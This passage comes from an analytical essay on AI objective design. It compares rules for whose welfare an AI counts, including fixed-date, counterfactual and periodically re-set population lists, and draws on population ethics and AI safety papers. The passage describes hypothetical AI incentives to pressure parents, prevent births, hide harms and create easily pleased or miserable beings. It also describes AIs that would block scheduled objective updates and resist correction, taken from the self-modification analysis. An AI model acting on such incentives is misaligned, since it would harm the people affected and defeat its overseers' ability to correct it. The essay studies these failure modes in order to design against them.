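Designers may also choose a date that favours particular groups. Baum warns that when several rules are ethically defensible, designers can pick the one that gives the result they want. A later date, for example, favours countries whose share of the world's population is growing. But if the date is in the past, designers can only choose among populations that existed, and outsiders can use ordinary population statistics to work out who gains from the choice.

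## The case for serving the people who would exist without the AI

Any reference date leaves out people born even a day later. A counterfactual rule includes the children people would have had without the AI and, later, those children's children, so the population served can still grow, shrink and change in character. But the AI gets no credit for people it adds, such as the 90 easily pleased newcomers in the small community.

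The rule can also stop people from rigging the list. The villain copies his mind a trillion times only because an AI is about to count minds. In a baseline world where nobody builds that AI, he has no reason to make the copies, so they don't count. The designers don't have to guess when someone first had a motive to cheat. But like a fixed date, the rule doesn't undo the effect of killings if the dead score 0.

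Another advantage, according to Everitt and colleagues, is that a counterfactual agent unsure which reward function would have emerged can plan for several possibilities, which may make it more careful about side effects. An AI that serves a baseline population would likewise have to consider people decades before their birth. If it were choosing where to bury toxic waste, for example, it would have to consider the people expected to live nearby in 2090.

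### From a baseline to a score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a template for such a rule in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if designers would struggle to say what it should be like and deliberate interference with it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example, and who will be born seems to fit too. Their method is to predict what would happen to the delicate part under some default behaviour, then evaluate the agent's real options as if that had happened.

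In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The short way is worth 10 points but is blocked by a person, and the long way is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. Their agent evaluates each option as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

For a population, the steps would be:

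1. The designers choose a baseline, such as a world in which nobody switches the AI on.
2. The AI predicts who would exist in that world.
3. For each plan, the AI predicts what would really happen and scores the result by how the people from step 2 fare.

Step 3 differs from the template because the ice-cream agent imagines the person on the path when it works out the consequences of each move, while the counterfactual rule uses the imagined population only to decide who counts. The AI therefore still takes into account any work that newcomers would really do for the residents.

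Farquhar and colleagues suggest that designers predict the delicate part by simulating the default behaviour, applying a rule about how things tend to develop, or assuming the present state continues. For a population, these might mean a model of the whole world without the AI, an ordinary population forecast, or the list of people alive now. A fixed-date rule therefore roughly approximates a counterfactual one. Farquhar and colleagues recommend assuming the present state continues only where relatively little change is likely, which may be true of a population over a month but not over a century.

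They tested all three methods in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating readers' preferences as the delicate part. Each method slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Simulating the default behaviour worked slightly better than the two shortcuts.

The test doesn't show that the method protects a population. Farquhar and colleagues left out readers' loyalty, which determines who uses the service, because they thought it was fine to win readers with good recommendations. The mix of readers changed about as fast as before. These precedents from AI research concern preferences and, in Everitt and colleagues' case, reward functions. Economists and philosophers have dealt more directly with people who might never exist.

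### Four readings of the rule

Step 3 is ambiguous when a plan changes who is born. Derek Parfit's classification of cases in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* helps show where this matters. If the same people exist under the plan as in the baseline, everyone has a score. If the same number of people exist but some are different, the designers must decide whether a replacement counts. If the number differs, they must also decide how to treat people who have no counterpart. Parfit thought cases with different numbers of people raise the hardest questions.

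The table gives four readings and shows how each would score the two plans for the small community.

| Reading | What the AI must do | A baseline person who is never born | HELP: average (total) | ADD: average (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roster | Make life go well for the particular people in the baseline | Scores 0 | 6.83 (82) | 4.17 (50) |
| Overlap | Make life go well for people who exist in both worlds | Drops out of the calculation | 6.83 (82) | 5 (50) |
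| Quota | Make life go well for as many people in each generation as the baseline contains, whoever they are | Leaves a place that someone else can fill; an empty place scores 0 | 6.83 (82) | 5.83 (70) |
| Jury | Bring about a future that the baseline people would rate highly | Still gives a rating, which the AI predicts | 7 (84) | 5 (60) |

Under the quota reading, two of the 90 newcomers take the places of the missing children. The jury figures assume that all twelve baseline people rate a future by the residents' average satisfaction. HELP ranks first under every reading, but the readings give the AI different motives about births.

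### What score to give a missing person

Under the roster reading, let *B* be the number of people in the baseline and *c* the score of someone who is never born. If a baseline person would score *s*, their birth changes the average by

(*s* − *c*) ÷ *B*

When *c* is 0, the AI gains from every baseline birth that leads to a score above 0. It gains as much from the birth of one child who scores 6 as from raising all ten residents' scores by 0.6.

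This becomes a problem when people change their minds. Suppose the AI could create new opportunities that would raise each resident to 7.5, and the parents, with more choices, would decide not to have the two children. The average over the roster would be 75 ÷ 12 = 6.25, below the 6.83 for HELP. Each resident would have to reach 8.2 for this plan to match HELP. The AI therefore has a reason to withhold the opportunities or to pressure the parents to have the children. It has a similar reason to keep contraception from people who would have had unplanned children in the baseline.

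The overlap reading removes this pressure if the AI maximises an average. The average still includes a resident who dies, because that resident has existed in both worlds, but it excludes a child who is never born. In the example, the parents' decision gives an average of 7.5, which is higher than the average under HELP.

This reading has some philosophical support. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* surveys theories on which a person's welfare matters differently depending on when or whether that person exists. One of them, comparativism, distinguishes people who exist in only one of the two outcomes being compared. Many such theories start from the claim that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing. If that is right, it is a mistake to score a child who never exists as though the child had led a terrible life.

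Thornley rejects these theories because of imagined cases in which one person divides into two. If someone in the baseline could copy her mind into software, designers would face a real case of this kind and would have to say which copy counts.

A more immediate difficulty with averaging is that the AI gains by preventing the birth of anyone who would score below the average of everyone else, as it does under a live rule. With the residents at 7, HELP averages 6.83 if the two children are born and 7 if they are not. If an inherited illness meant that the children would score only 2, HELP would average 6.17 with them born, and the AI would gain even more by preventing their births. Adding scores instead doesn't solve the problem, because someone left out of a total contributes 0, so the AI again has a motive to bring about every baseline birth.

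A better option may be to compare each person's life with the life they would have had in the baseline. Someone who is never born then contributes neither a gain nor a loss, just as if *c* were their baseline score. Suppose that all twelve people would score 5 without the AI. HELP produces a total gain of 22 points, including 2 from the children. The gain would be 20 if the AI carried out HELP but prevented the births, and 25 if it opened up the new opportunities and the parents chose to have no children. The AI now respects the parents' choice and has no reason to prevent the births under HELP.

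The AI still has a motive to prevent a birth when a plan would make the child worse off than in the baseline. If a new factory would lower a child's score from 5 to 3, the AI would gain 2 points by preventing the child's birth. This option also requires the AI to predict who would have lived and how well each of their lives would have gone.

Economists face a similar choice when they ask whether a country has too few births. Their usual standard, Pareto efficiency, is met when nobody can gain without someone else losing, but it applies only to a fixed set of people. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) extended it in two ways. A-efficiency, like the overlap reading, compares two arrangements by the welfare of the people alive in both. P-efficiency, like the roster reading, covers everyone who might be born, so it needs a figure for the welfare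 of people who are never born. Golosov and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can observe that figure.

Pérez-Nievas (2023), in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth. Do children have too many rights?*, objects that A-efficiency can treat an extra birth as an improvement because the parents gain, however badly the new person fares. P-efficiency has a similar flaw if the utility assigned to the unborn is very low. The same objection applies to the roster and overlap readings, which give no weight to people an AI adds, even if they are miserable workers who make the residents richer. Designers could borrow from what Thornley calls asymmetric views, which count the bad lives of extra people but not the good ones.

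Pérez-Nievas treats the figure for the unborn as the minimum that new people must get for adding them not to make society worse. This minimum is at least what living members of the same generation get. Using it in an AI's objective would remove the reward for bringing about baseline people who fare worse than their peers.

However, Pérez-Nievas designed the threshold for judging economies, and an AI that maximised a score based on it could exploit it. Suppose a hundred children would be born in the baseline, and the designers give each missing child the same score as the living ones. The AI could let only one child be born and raise that child's score to 10, and the other 99 would then count as 10 each.

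### Places instead of people

Under the quota reading, the AI gains by filling a place in a generation, no matter which person fills it. This suits ordinary population forecasts, which predict how many people will exist but not who they will be. It also makes the rule less sensitive to small disturbances that change which children parents conceive, a difficulty that a later section examines. Thornley describes "wide" views that work similarly. They first match people across two outcomes by identity and then pair off those left over, usually as many as possible, so a child born instead of another can count as that child's counterpart.

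But some kinds of population shaping raise the score again. Suppose the AI raises the residents to 7, as in HELP, but replaces the two expected children with two newcomers who score 10. The average is 7.5, compared with 6.83 for HELP. The quota limits how many newcomers can add to the score, but not how easy they are to please. After a few generations, the AI could have chosen everyone it serves.

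Designers could replace the headcount with a profile, requiring, for example, that whoever takes a child's place is human and has parents in the community. Each condition leaves the AI less choice but requires predicting the baseline in more detail. If a profile fit only one person, the quota would become a roster again.

The designers would also need a rule for generations larger than the baseline predicts. If the AI could choose who fills the places, it would pick the happiest people. The problem doesn't arise for Millian efficiency, a standard that Pérez-Nievas uses, because it compares only arrangements in which all members of a generation fare alike. Real generations are unequal, so the designers might give every place the average score of everyone born in that generation. The AI could still raise this average by creating people who are easy to please, as it could under a live rule,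 but it would gain nothing by making the generation larger than the quota.

### Baseline people as judges

The jury reading is closest to the counterfactual reward function, because the imagined world supplies the standard for judging the real one. It also resembles Hibbard's design, except that the judges are the people who would exist in the baseline.

Someone who would exist without the AI is a judge even if they are never born, so the AI doesn't automatically gain by causing the birth. It would gain if the judges wanted the birth, or if meeting the person would help it predict their rating. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent can learn what its reward function would have been in a hypothetical world, provided that the function has stable causes that work the same way there as in the actual world, and that the agent can learn how they work. An AI might manage this for an adult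 whose views it already knows. For a child who is never born, it would have to work out what values the child would have formed through an upbringing that never happened.

If the judges care only about their own lives, those who are never born must rate a future without themselves, and we again have to decide what score to give them. If they care about others, the result depends on whom they care about. A judge who scores each future by the average satisfaction of everyone alive, newcomers included, would give HELP 6.83 and ADD 9.5. If six of the twelve judges did this and the other six considered only the residents, ADD would win by an average of 7.25 to 6.92. The AI would then create the 90 newcomers and leave the residents at 5, even though it would gain nothing by changing who the judges are.

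## What each rule gives people born later

Both safeguards rank HELP above ADD, but they disagree about plans that benefit people alive now at the expense of those about to be born. The small community's AI also has a plan of this kind:

- **NEGLECT**: the AI spends the children's share of the community's savings on the residents, which raises each resident to 7.5. The two children arrive as expected but score only 1.

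| Rule | HELP: average (total) | NEGLECT: average (total) |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 6.83 (82) | 6.42 (77) |
| Fixed-date | 7 (70) | 7.5 (75) |
| Counterfactual | 6.83 (82) | 6.42 (77) |

NEGLECT scores highest only under the fixed-date rule. Under that rule, the AI gains half a point for each resident and does not count the five points that each child loses. The same twelve people exist under both plans, so this isn't population shaping. The AI is doing what its designers asked, and even a live rule would have led it to the better choice.

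Most versions of the counterfactual rule favour HELP. The roster, overlap and quota readings all give the figures in the table, because both children are born. HELP gains 22 points and NEGLECT gains 17 when each life is compared with its baseline score of 5. The jury reading favours HELP less reliably, since NEGLECT would win by 7.5 to 7 if all twelve judges rated a future by the residents' satisfaction alone.

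### How quickly the list empties

One day after its reference date, a global fixed-date rule leaves out more than 350,000 babies, a tiny share of humanity. The share left out grows as people alive on that date die and others are born. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the latest edition, allows an estimate of how fast it would grow if the rule covered everyone alive on 1 July 2026.

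Visic, in *Population Projections by Country to 2100*, gives the world totals from the UN's central projection: 8.30 billion people in 2026, 9.66 billion in 2050 and 10.18 billion in 2100. The total for 2075 should be about 10.2 billion, since it lies between 10.19 billion in 2070 and a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084. The number of survivors from 2026 takes a little more work:

- In 2050, everyone on the list is at least 24. Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, gives 3.25 billion people under 25 and 2.61 billion under 20 for that year, which means about 0.13 billion at each age from 20 to 24. About 3.12 billion people are therefore under 24, and the other 6.54 billion were alive in 2026.
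- In 2075, everyone on the list is at least 49. The United Nations projects 2.2 billion people aged 65 or over by the late 2070s, which suggests about 2.1 billion in 2075. Those aged 50 to 64 were children under 15 in 2025, when there were 2.01 billion of them. If 90% survive, they add 1.81 billion. Babies born in the year before the reference date add another 0.12 billion, for a total of about 4.0 billion.
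- In 2100, everyone on the list is at least 74. The Pew Research Center gives 2.4 billion people aged 65 or over. In a separate forecast from *The Lancet*, which Hood (2020) reported, about 37% of people over 65 are also over 80. If a little over a third of the rest are 74 or older, the list has about 1.4 billion survivors.

| Year | Survivors from 2026 | Share of the list still alive | Share of everyone then living |
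|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 6.5 billion | 79% | 68% |
| 2075 | 4.0 billion | 49% | 40% |
| 2100 | 1.4 billion | 17% | 14% |

The figure for 2050 already includes the UN's projected deaths. The 90% survival rate behind the 2075 figure is an assumption, but a rate of 85% or 95% would change the result by only 0.1 billion. Brookings' *Living into the 22nd century* provides a rough check on the last row. It estimated in 2020 that more than 900 million people then alive could reach the next century. They would be at least 80 in 2100, and the method used here puts about 880 million people in that age group.

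Birth rates hardly affect the number of survivors, but they do affect the survivors' share of the population. In 2100 survivors would be about 20% of humanity under the UN's low-fertility scenario and 10% under its high-fertility one. If we draw straight lines between the dates in the table, people on the list live about 53% of all the years of human life between 2026 and 2100, and people whose welfare adds nothing to the score live the other 47%.

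Under the fixed-date rule, nobody under 74 would count by 2100. An AI choosing between a school and a hospital for the elderly would have no direct reason to build the school. Axel Gosseries, in a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), considers much milder proposals to favour one age group by giving elderly citizens' votes less weight, and concludes that they face serious objections.

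A powerful AI might also lengthen people's lives, and it would have a strong reason to if the dead score 0. More people on the list would then survive, but everyone born later would still be excluded. If lives did not become much longer, the last person on the list would die around the middle of the next century. After that, an AI that scores the dead at 0 could gain nothing and would be indifferent between a thriving world and an empty one.

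### Whether living people's concern is enough

Defenders of a fixed date can reply that people on the list care about their descendants, so an AI that satisfies the people on the list will have to look after their children too. Under Hibbard's design, where people rate whole futures, parents in the small community would be unlikely to give NEGLECT a 7.5.

A small calculation shows how much concern the reply needs. Suppose each resident's rating is a mixture of their own satisfaction and the children's average, with a weight *w* on the children. The ratings are then

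HELP: 7(1 − *w*) + 6*w* = 7 − *w*

NEGLECT: 7.5(1 − *w*) + 1*w* = 7.5 − 6.5*w*

HELP wins if the residents' average *w* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Most parents surely care more than that. But the average covers all ten residents, so if only the two parents care, each of them needs a weight above 45%. Childless people often care about other people's children, so the other eight probably have weights above zero, but the lower those weights are, the higher the parents' weights must be for HELP to win.

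The reply is weaker if the AI counts only how satisfied the listed people are, because the children then matter only when their parents know how they are doing. The AI could then score higher by choosing NEGLECT and hiding the result, or by delaying the harm until the parents are dead.

Concern for distant generations is harder to judge. Suppose parents give each child 40% of the weight they give themselves, each grandchild 40% of that, and so on. Each ancestor's concern fades quickly, but the number of ancestors doubles with each generation back. If they are all different people and all on the list, their total concern for someone *n* generations away is (2 × 0.4)ⁿ times what one person feels for themselves. After six generations, that is still 26%. With 20% at each step, it is 0.4%. Distance alone therefore doesn't defeat the reply, but a moderate change in how much people care makes a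 large difference to someone born in 2200. This calculation also assumes that the AI continues to use the ratings of people who have died. Otherwise, the ancestors' concern is gone long before 2200.

Some people will have nobody on the list who cares about them. Others may belong to a group that many listed people dislike, and a preference-based objective would count that dislike against them. Arrhenius, also in Bowman's collection, discusses "nosy preferences", such as one person's disgust at what another reads. He argues that even intense disgust gives nobody a claim to control what the other person reads. Designers could try to exclude hostile preferences, but that would not help people whom nobody on the list cares about.

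One reason for caution is that people who gain the vote may not help others win it. Robert Goodin, in the same volume, recalls that during the campaign for Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper expected the newly enfranchised to do so. Many of the middle class who gained the vote instead wanted to preserve the institutions they had attacked. The comparison is weakest for the next generation, because parents love their children in a way that voters do not love strangers, and stronger for later ones.

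*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* raises similar worries about AI systems that learn their goals from people. Pooling the preferences of existing people, it warns, may commit an AI to person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Pooling may also lead to a "dictatorship of the present", in which later generations have no say in how outcomes are ranked. By contrast, under most readings of the counterfactual rule, an unloved child counts as much as any other, as long as the AI predicts that the child would exist.

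### Votes for people who do not exist yet

Arrhenius starts from the All Affected Principle, which holds that people ought to have influence over decisions that affect them in relevant ways. Future people cannot vote, so he imagines that each has a guardian angel who votes for whatever is best for that person. Each vote's weight equals how much the person stands to gain or lose, and the option with the greater total weight wins.

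In a choice between HELP and NEGLECT, each resident has half a point at stake and votes for NEGLECT, while each child's angel has five points at stake and votes for HELP. HELP wins 10 to 5. A fixed-date rule amounts to holding the same vote without the angels.

For HELP and ADD, the result depends on whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. If it can, each of the 90 newcomers has ten points at stake, and their angels cast votes worth 900 points for ADD. The residents have two points each at stake and the children six, so HELP gets only 32. Arrhenius shows that such a system always ranks outcomes by total welfare. It therefore leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, since enough people with barely good lives can outvote everyone else. He notes that this could be a reason to reject the voting system or a new reason to accept the conclusion.

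If existing cannot be better or worse than never existing, people who exist under only one option neither gain nor lose from the choice, and HELP beats ADD by 20 to 0. Arrhenius remarks that present people would then probably "rule the world", because most future people exist under some options and not others. This fact gives rise to the non-identity problem.

The roster reading of the counterfactual rule gives a different result from both. It admits the two children's angels because the children would exist without the AI, and excludes the newcomers' angels because the newcomers would not. HELP wins 32 to 0. Designers don't have to decide whether existence can benefit people in general, but they do have to choose a score for a baseline child who is never born, as the previous section showed.

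### How the rules relate to population ethics

Several positions in population ethics also specify whose welfare counts. The table shows which of the three plans would be best under each position if the AI added up the welfare of those people.

| Position | Who counts | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People alive now | NEGLECT |
| Necessitarianism | People who exist whatever the AI chooses | NEGLECT |
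| Actualism | People who exist at some time in the actual world | HELP or ADD, depending on which the AI chooses |
| Total view | Everyone who exists under each plan | ADD |

On its reference date, a fixed-date rule counts the same people as presentism, but the two diverge as time passes. A presentist in 2075 would count all 10.2 billion people then alive, while a rule fixed at 2026 would still count only people who were alive in 2026. Moving the date forward would bring the two closer, but it would cause problems that the next section examines.

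Necessitarianism strangely lets an AI disregard later-born people if it could prevent their births. If the only choices are HELP and NEGLECT, both children exist either way, so they count and HELP wins. Once ADD becomes available, there is a plan under which the children are never born, so they no longer count and NEGLECT wins, even if the AI never carries out ADD. A more powerful AI would have more ways to prevent births, so it would have to consider fewer later-born people. Arrhenius avoids this in his voting system by comparing plans two at a time. The counterfactual rule also avoids it, because extra options for the AI do not change who would exist without it.

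Actualism has a different difficulty because the AI's choice determines who is actual. Suppose the AI chooses HELP. The twelve actual people get a total of 82, and would have got 77 under NEGLECT and 50 under ADD, so HELP was right. Now suppose it chooses ADD. The hundred actual people get 950. Under NEGLECT, the residents would have had 75 and the newcomers nothing, so ADD was right as well. An AI could justify either choice after making it. The counterfactual rule uses the baseline in place of the actual world, and the AI's choice cannot change the baseline.

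### The lives an AI could add

Someone who accepts the total view will object that both safeguards rule out something valuable. In a version of HELP where each resident gives up 0.01 points and the AI adds 90 people who score 10, the total rises from 82 to 981.9. But the average falls from 7 to 6.99 under the fixed-date rule and from 6.833 to 6.825 under the counterfactual rule, so an AI following either rule would refuse. If the newcomers' lives really are that good, refusing gives up a great deal to spare the residents a loss they would barely notice.

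Dean Spears and Orri Stefánsson, in a chapter of Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), weaken the usual objection to the total view, which is that it must be wrong because it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. They examine variable-value views, on which each extra life adds less value as the population grows. Philosophers have proposed such views partly to avoid that conclusion. Spears and Stefánsson assume that humanity has a long and prosperous future, and that adding someone as well off as a professor in a rich country in 2020 never makes the world worse. They find that variable-value views then favour many particular populations with barely good lives over populations of very happy people. This removes one reason for preferring a variable-value view. The argument doesn't show that the total view is right, and it doesn't apply to person-affecting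 views, because it treats people as interchangeable.

The person-affecting reply is that if the AI doesn't create the 90 newcomers, nobody misses out. The residents' loss may be tiny, but it is a loss to someone. This reply is strongest if existence can never be better for a person than non-existence. Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert, also in Roussos and Bowman's volume, argue that the idea that existence can be better is at least coherent. If they are right, a defender of the reply needs to explain why such a benefit doesn't count, rather than just dismiss the idea as incoherent.

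Designers may have reason to deny the AI credit for new people even if the total view is true. On that view the AI's best plan is ADD or a much larger version of it, and a mistake about the newcomers' happiness would be enormous. Under either safeguard, the residents can still choose to enlarge the population by having more children, and if the objective counts their preferences, the AI has a reason to help them. A supporter of the total view could accept this as a cautious arrangement for the first advanced systems, although each decade of delay would mean that some good lives never happened.

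*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* argues that designers should not commit an AI to one disputed answer in population ethics, and that its objective should sometimes leave two outcomes unranked. The AI might then ask people which of the two they want. The paper proves that escaping a cycle of conflicting principles requires making at least two comparisons uncertain. Such an AI could treat HELP as clearly better than NEGLECT and leave the choice between HELP and ADD to people. Under either safeguard as described so far, the AI would make that choice itself and would always decide against the newcomers.

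### People whom an AI creates to suffer

An AI under either safeguard also loses nothing by creating miserable people. Suppose the satisfaction scale extends below 0, where a negative score means a life not worth living. If the AI creates 50 workers who score −8, and their labour raises the ten residents and two children to 9, the average is 9 under both safeguards, well above HELP. Under a live rule it would be −4.7. The safeguards therefore lead the AI to do something terrible that the live rule they replace would have prevented.

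Designers could build the asymmetry that Thornley describes into either rule, so that the bad lives of extra people count but the good ones don't:

score = total for the people served + any negative scores of everyone else

The AI still gets no points for the 90 happy newcomers in ADD, but the 50 workers now subtract 400 points. Its total falls from 108 to −292, and the plan loses. The change doesn't help the children in NEGLECT under a fixed-date rule, because a score of 1 is poor but not negative.

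It also gives a fixed-date AI a new reason to prevent births. Nobody born after the reference date can add to the score, but any of them might have a terrible life and subtract from it. If one child in a hundred would score −5, each birth lowers the AI's expected score by 0.05 points. The AI would score best if nobody on the list had any more children, unless those children would help people on the list. Under the roster reading of the counterfactual rule, children who would exist anyway count in full, so their good lives can outweigh the risk. The AI then has this reason to prevent births only for people who would not have existed without it.

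A prohibition might work better than a penalty. Designers could forbid the AI to create people without human approval, which would leave parents free to have children and would not depend on the exact score assigned to a miserable life. But someone would still have to define what counts as creating a person, especially in software. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, in Bowman's collection, argue that an artificial system would have to be sentient or conscious before a democracy had reason to include it, and they doubt that any ever will be. If some systems can suffer, an AI under this prohibition would gain by building workers that should count as people but don't pass the official test.

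## What happens when the reference date is moved forward

The obvious remedy for a list that slowly empties is to redraw it from time to time. Under a re-set rule, the AI serves the people alive on the latest reference date until that date moves forward. With an annual re-set and today's birth rate, at most about 130 million children would not yet be on the list at any time, and each would be added by their first birthday.

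Hibbard argues for updating both the list and the values the AI takes from the people on it. He accepts that a changing objective is risky, but he thinks it is riskier to keep one that no longer matches what people care about. People's values will change as they become richer and better educated, and few of us would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. His AI therefore redefines its objective periodically, whether or not the change serves its current objective.

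Moving the date forward can update people's values, the list of people who count, or both. If the AI updated only the values, it would take into account that a woman on the 2026 list had changed her mind by 2060, but her grandchildren would still not count. Updating only the list would add her grandchildren, but the AI would still judge her life by what she wanted in 2026. The difficulties below come mostly from updating the list.

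### One budget for two lists

Suppose the small community has 120 units of food to last for two periods. Only the ten residents are on the list in the first period. The two children are born between the periods, and resetting the date adds them to the list for the second. Each person's satisfaction in a period is the square root of their share, so each extra unit of food adds less satisfaction than the one before. The AI adds up the satisfaction of everyone on its list, so equal shares are best within each period.

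An AI that ignores the coming re-set plans for the same ten people throughout. If it spends *x* units now, it expects a total of

10√(*x*/10) + 10√((120 − *x*)/10)

This is highest at *x* = 60, which would give each resident 6 units in each period. But when the second period arrives, the AI has twelve people to serve and gives each of them 5.

An AI that foresees the re-set knows that it will later divide whatever is left among twelve people. Its present list still has only the residents on it, so it maximises

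10√(*x*/10) + 10√((120 − *x*)/12)

The AI spends about 65.5 units now, because the residents will have to share any savings with the children. If it can block the children's enrolment, it goes back to spending 60 now and 60 later, and the residents keep everything.

| AI | Spent now | Left for later | Residents' total | Children's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the re-set | 60 | 60 | 46.86 | 4.47 |
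| Foresees it but cannot block it | 65.5 | 54.5 | 46.90 | 4.26 |
| Foresees it and blocks it | 60 | 60 | 48.99 | 0 |
| Counts all twelve from the start | 54.5 | 65.5 | 46.71 | 4.67 |

Spending early gains the residents less than 0.05 points, while blocking the enrolment gains them another 2.09. The AI could block it by interfering with the re-set or by preventing the births, since either would leave it with ten people to serve.

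If the date never moved, the AI in this example would have no reason to prevent births. It would give the children nothing, so their arrival would not make the residents worse off. Designers would move the date forward to help people born later, but doing so can give the AI a reason to stop those people from being born.

The motive grows with the number of newcomers. If 90 people were due to join instead of two, an AI that could not block them would spend 109 of the 120 units in the first period, leaving about a tenth of a unit for each of the 100 people in the second.

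### Foreseeing the change or ignoring it

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies a more general version of this choice. It classifies agents that can rewrite their own objectives by how they plan for the result.

| Agent | Objective it uses to score the future | Objective it expects to guide its later choices | Attitude to changing its objective | Main risk |
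|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later | Current or later | Seeks change | It cares only about surviving to enjoy easy reward |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent | It damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Current | Later | Avoids change | It resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its objective. A hedonistic agent gives itself an objective that rates every situation as perfect, and they prove that no other plan scores higher for such an agent. A realistic agent keeps its objective because it predicts that its future self would otherwise stop trying to win at chess. For an ignorant agent, they prove that rewriting the objective doesn't change the score the agent expects, so it may or may not rewrite it.

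A hedonistic AI would turn a re-set rule back into a live rule, because it would score each future moment by the list in force at that moment. To avoid this, designers have to make the AI score every plan by the list in force when it makes the plan. Such an AI is either a realistic agent, which foresees the re-set, or an ignorant agent, which ignores it. The gridworld agents that considered or ignored time inconsistency differed in the same way.

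The 2016 analysis covers only agents that change themselves, but a realistic agent also resists correction by its designers. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent whose objective changes as it learns may want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Re-setting the list changes the AI's objective on a schedule, so the AI would similarly want to cancel the schedule. Hibbard describes the same conflict in his own design. The updates are part of the AI's definition, but its actions maximise its current objective, so it might act to remove the updates.

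An AI that ignores the re-set has no reason to interfere with it. Such an AI can still be well informed. As Everitt and colleagues note, an agent could understand that its objective may change and still choose as if it would not. In the food example, it also treats the children fairly well, giving them 5 units each, while an AI that counted all twelve from the start would give them 5.45.

However, its indifference also gives such an AI no reason to protect the re-set. It might save electricity by scrapping the computer that holds the register, or do nothing while a faction replaces the names. It may also abandon projects it has started, such as a retirement home for the residents that is half-built when the children join and need a school. And a re-set cannot undo what the AI has already done. Under NEGLECT, the AI could spend the children's savings the day before they join the list, and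 the money would still be gone once they counted in full.

For an AI that serves a list of people, ignoring the re-set still looks like the better choice. Human officials can guard a register and keep to a timetable, but they may be unable to stop a very capable AI from keeping its present list.

### Shaping between re-sets

Both remaining kinds of AI score their plans by the current list, so neither gains by creating people just because they are easy to please. But people the AI creates for other reasons will join the list at the next re-set. In an earlier example, 90 newcomers worked for the residents and raised each resident from 5 to 9. An AI that ignores the re-set would create these workers. They would then make up nine-tenths of the list at the next re-set, and if they wanted the residents' land, the AI might give it to them.

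An AI that foresees the re-set would want its future self to stay loyal to the present members, so it would try to keep the workers off the list or, more subtly, design them to agree with the residents. Suppose the ten residents want a quiet park and the AI creates 90 minds that also love quiet parks. Once those minds join, even fifty children who wanted a playground would be outvoted 100 to 50.

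Hibbard tried to remove both the motive to block updates and the motive to change people. If the AI judges each action by the people who existed just before that action, it learns to expect its objective to evolve and has no reason to freeze that objective. But it can then gain by changing people. If it instead judges every action by the people who existed at one date, it gains nothing by changing people but may have a reason to stop that date from being moved.

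He chose the first option and added a filter. The filter compares how two groups would rate the events that followed an action: people as they were just before the action, and people as they are at some later time. If the later people rate the events more highly, the action may have worked by altering people or adding contented ones, so the AI gives it a value of 0. The strictest version rejects an action if the rating is higher at any later time. Of two looser versions, one uses the average over all later times and the other gives more weight to times further away.

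Suppose people rate events by their own satisfaction. The filter rejects ADD because the residents would give it 5 and the hundred people alive afterwards would give it 9.5. HELP passes because the residents would give it 7 and the twelve people alive afterwards would give it 6.83. But if the children turned out happier than their parents and gave it 9, the later rating would be 7.33, and the strict filter would reject HELP only because the next generation was content.

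The filter also fails to catch the minds that love quiet parks. If they rate events exactly as the residents would, the two ratings are equal and the AI can go ahead. Hibbard argues that avoiding a built-in conflict between the updates and the objective makes his AI less likely to rewrite itself, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it would keep to its design.

### Letting members decide who joins

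Someone also has to decide who goes on the new list. Hibbard suggests admitting anyone the existing members judge, by consensus, to be human. He wants this to include beings created in new ways whose values deserve to count.

Hibbard asks members whether a newcomer is human, not whether they would like to share with the newcomer. But their answer affects how much they get. In the food example, admitting the two children cuts each resident's second helping from 6 units to 5. Groups have often denied others full standing when it was profitable, and Hibbard notes that slavery persisted in the United States for most of a century after its constitution established a democracy.

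The result also depends on how many residents must agree to form a "consensus". If all must agree, one resident with a grudge against the parents can keep their children off the list. If a majority is enough, six of the ten residents can admit ten allies and control 16 of the 20 places. Raising the threshold makes it harder to stack the list but easier to exclude people.

Designers could avoid part of this problem by enrolling members' children automatically and holding a vote only in unfamiliar cases, such as minds that run as software. Members could then no longer exclude the two children because of a grudge. An AI that foresees the re-set would still have a motive to prevent their births, and it could influence the remaining votes by choosing what members learn about each candidate.

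Software minds are the hardest case because their creators could make so many of them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies to reduce the incentive to make them.

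*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests more specific measures. A government could set quotas for reproduction, or require creators to put up enough money in advance to meet the new minds' needs. It could also make people share their vote with any copies they create. If one of ten residents made 90 copies of herself, one person, one vote would give her and her copies 91 votes out of 100. Under vote-sharing, they would have one vote out of ten between them, so copying would gain her no extra votes.

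Vote-sharing works less well if the AI's objective counts welfare, because each copy's suffering would then have only 1/91 of the weight of another resident's. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same functions and conscious experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They allow that practical reasons might justify giving such beings different legal rights, but it is harder to justify ignoring most of a being's pain. If the AI itself creates a mind, that mind would get no weight unless the designers made an exception, because the AI has no vote to share.

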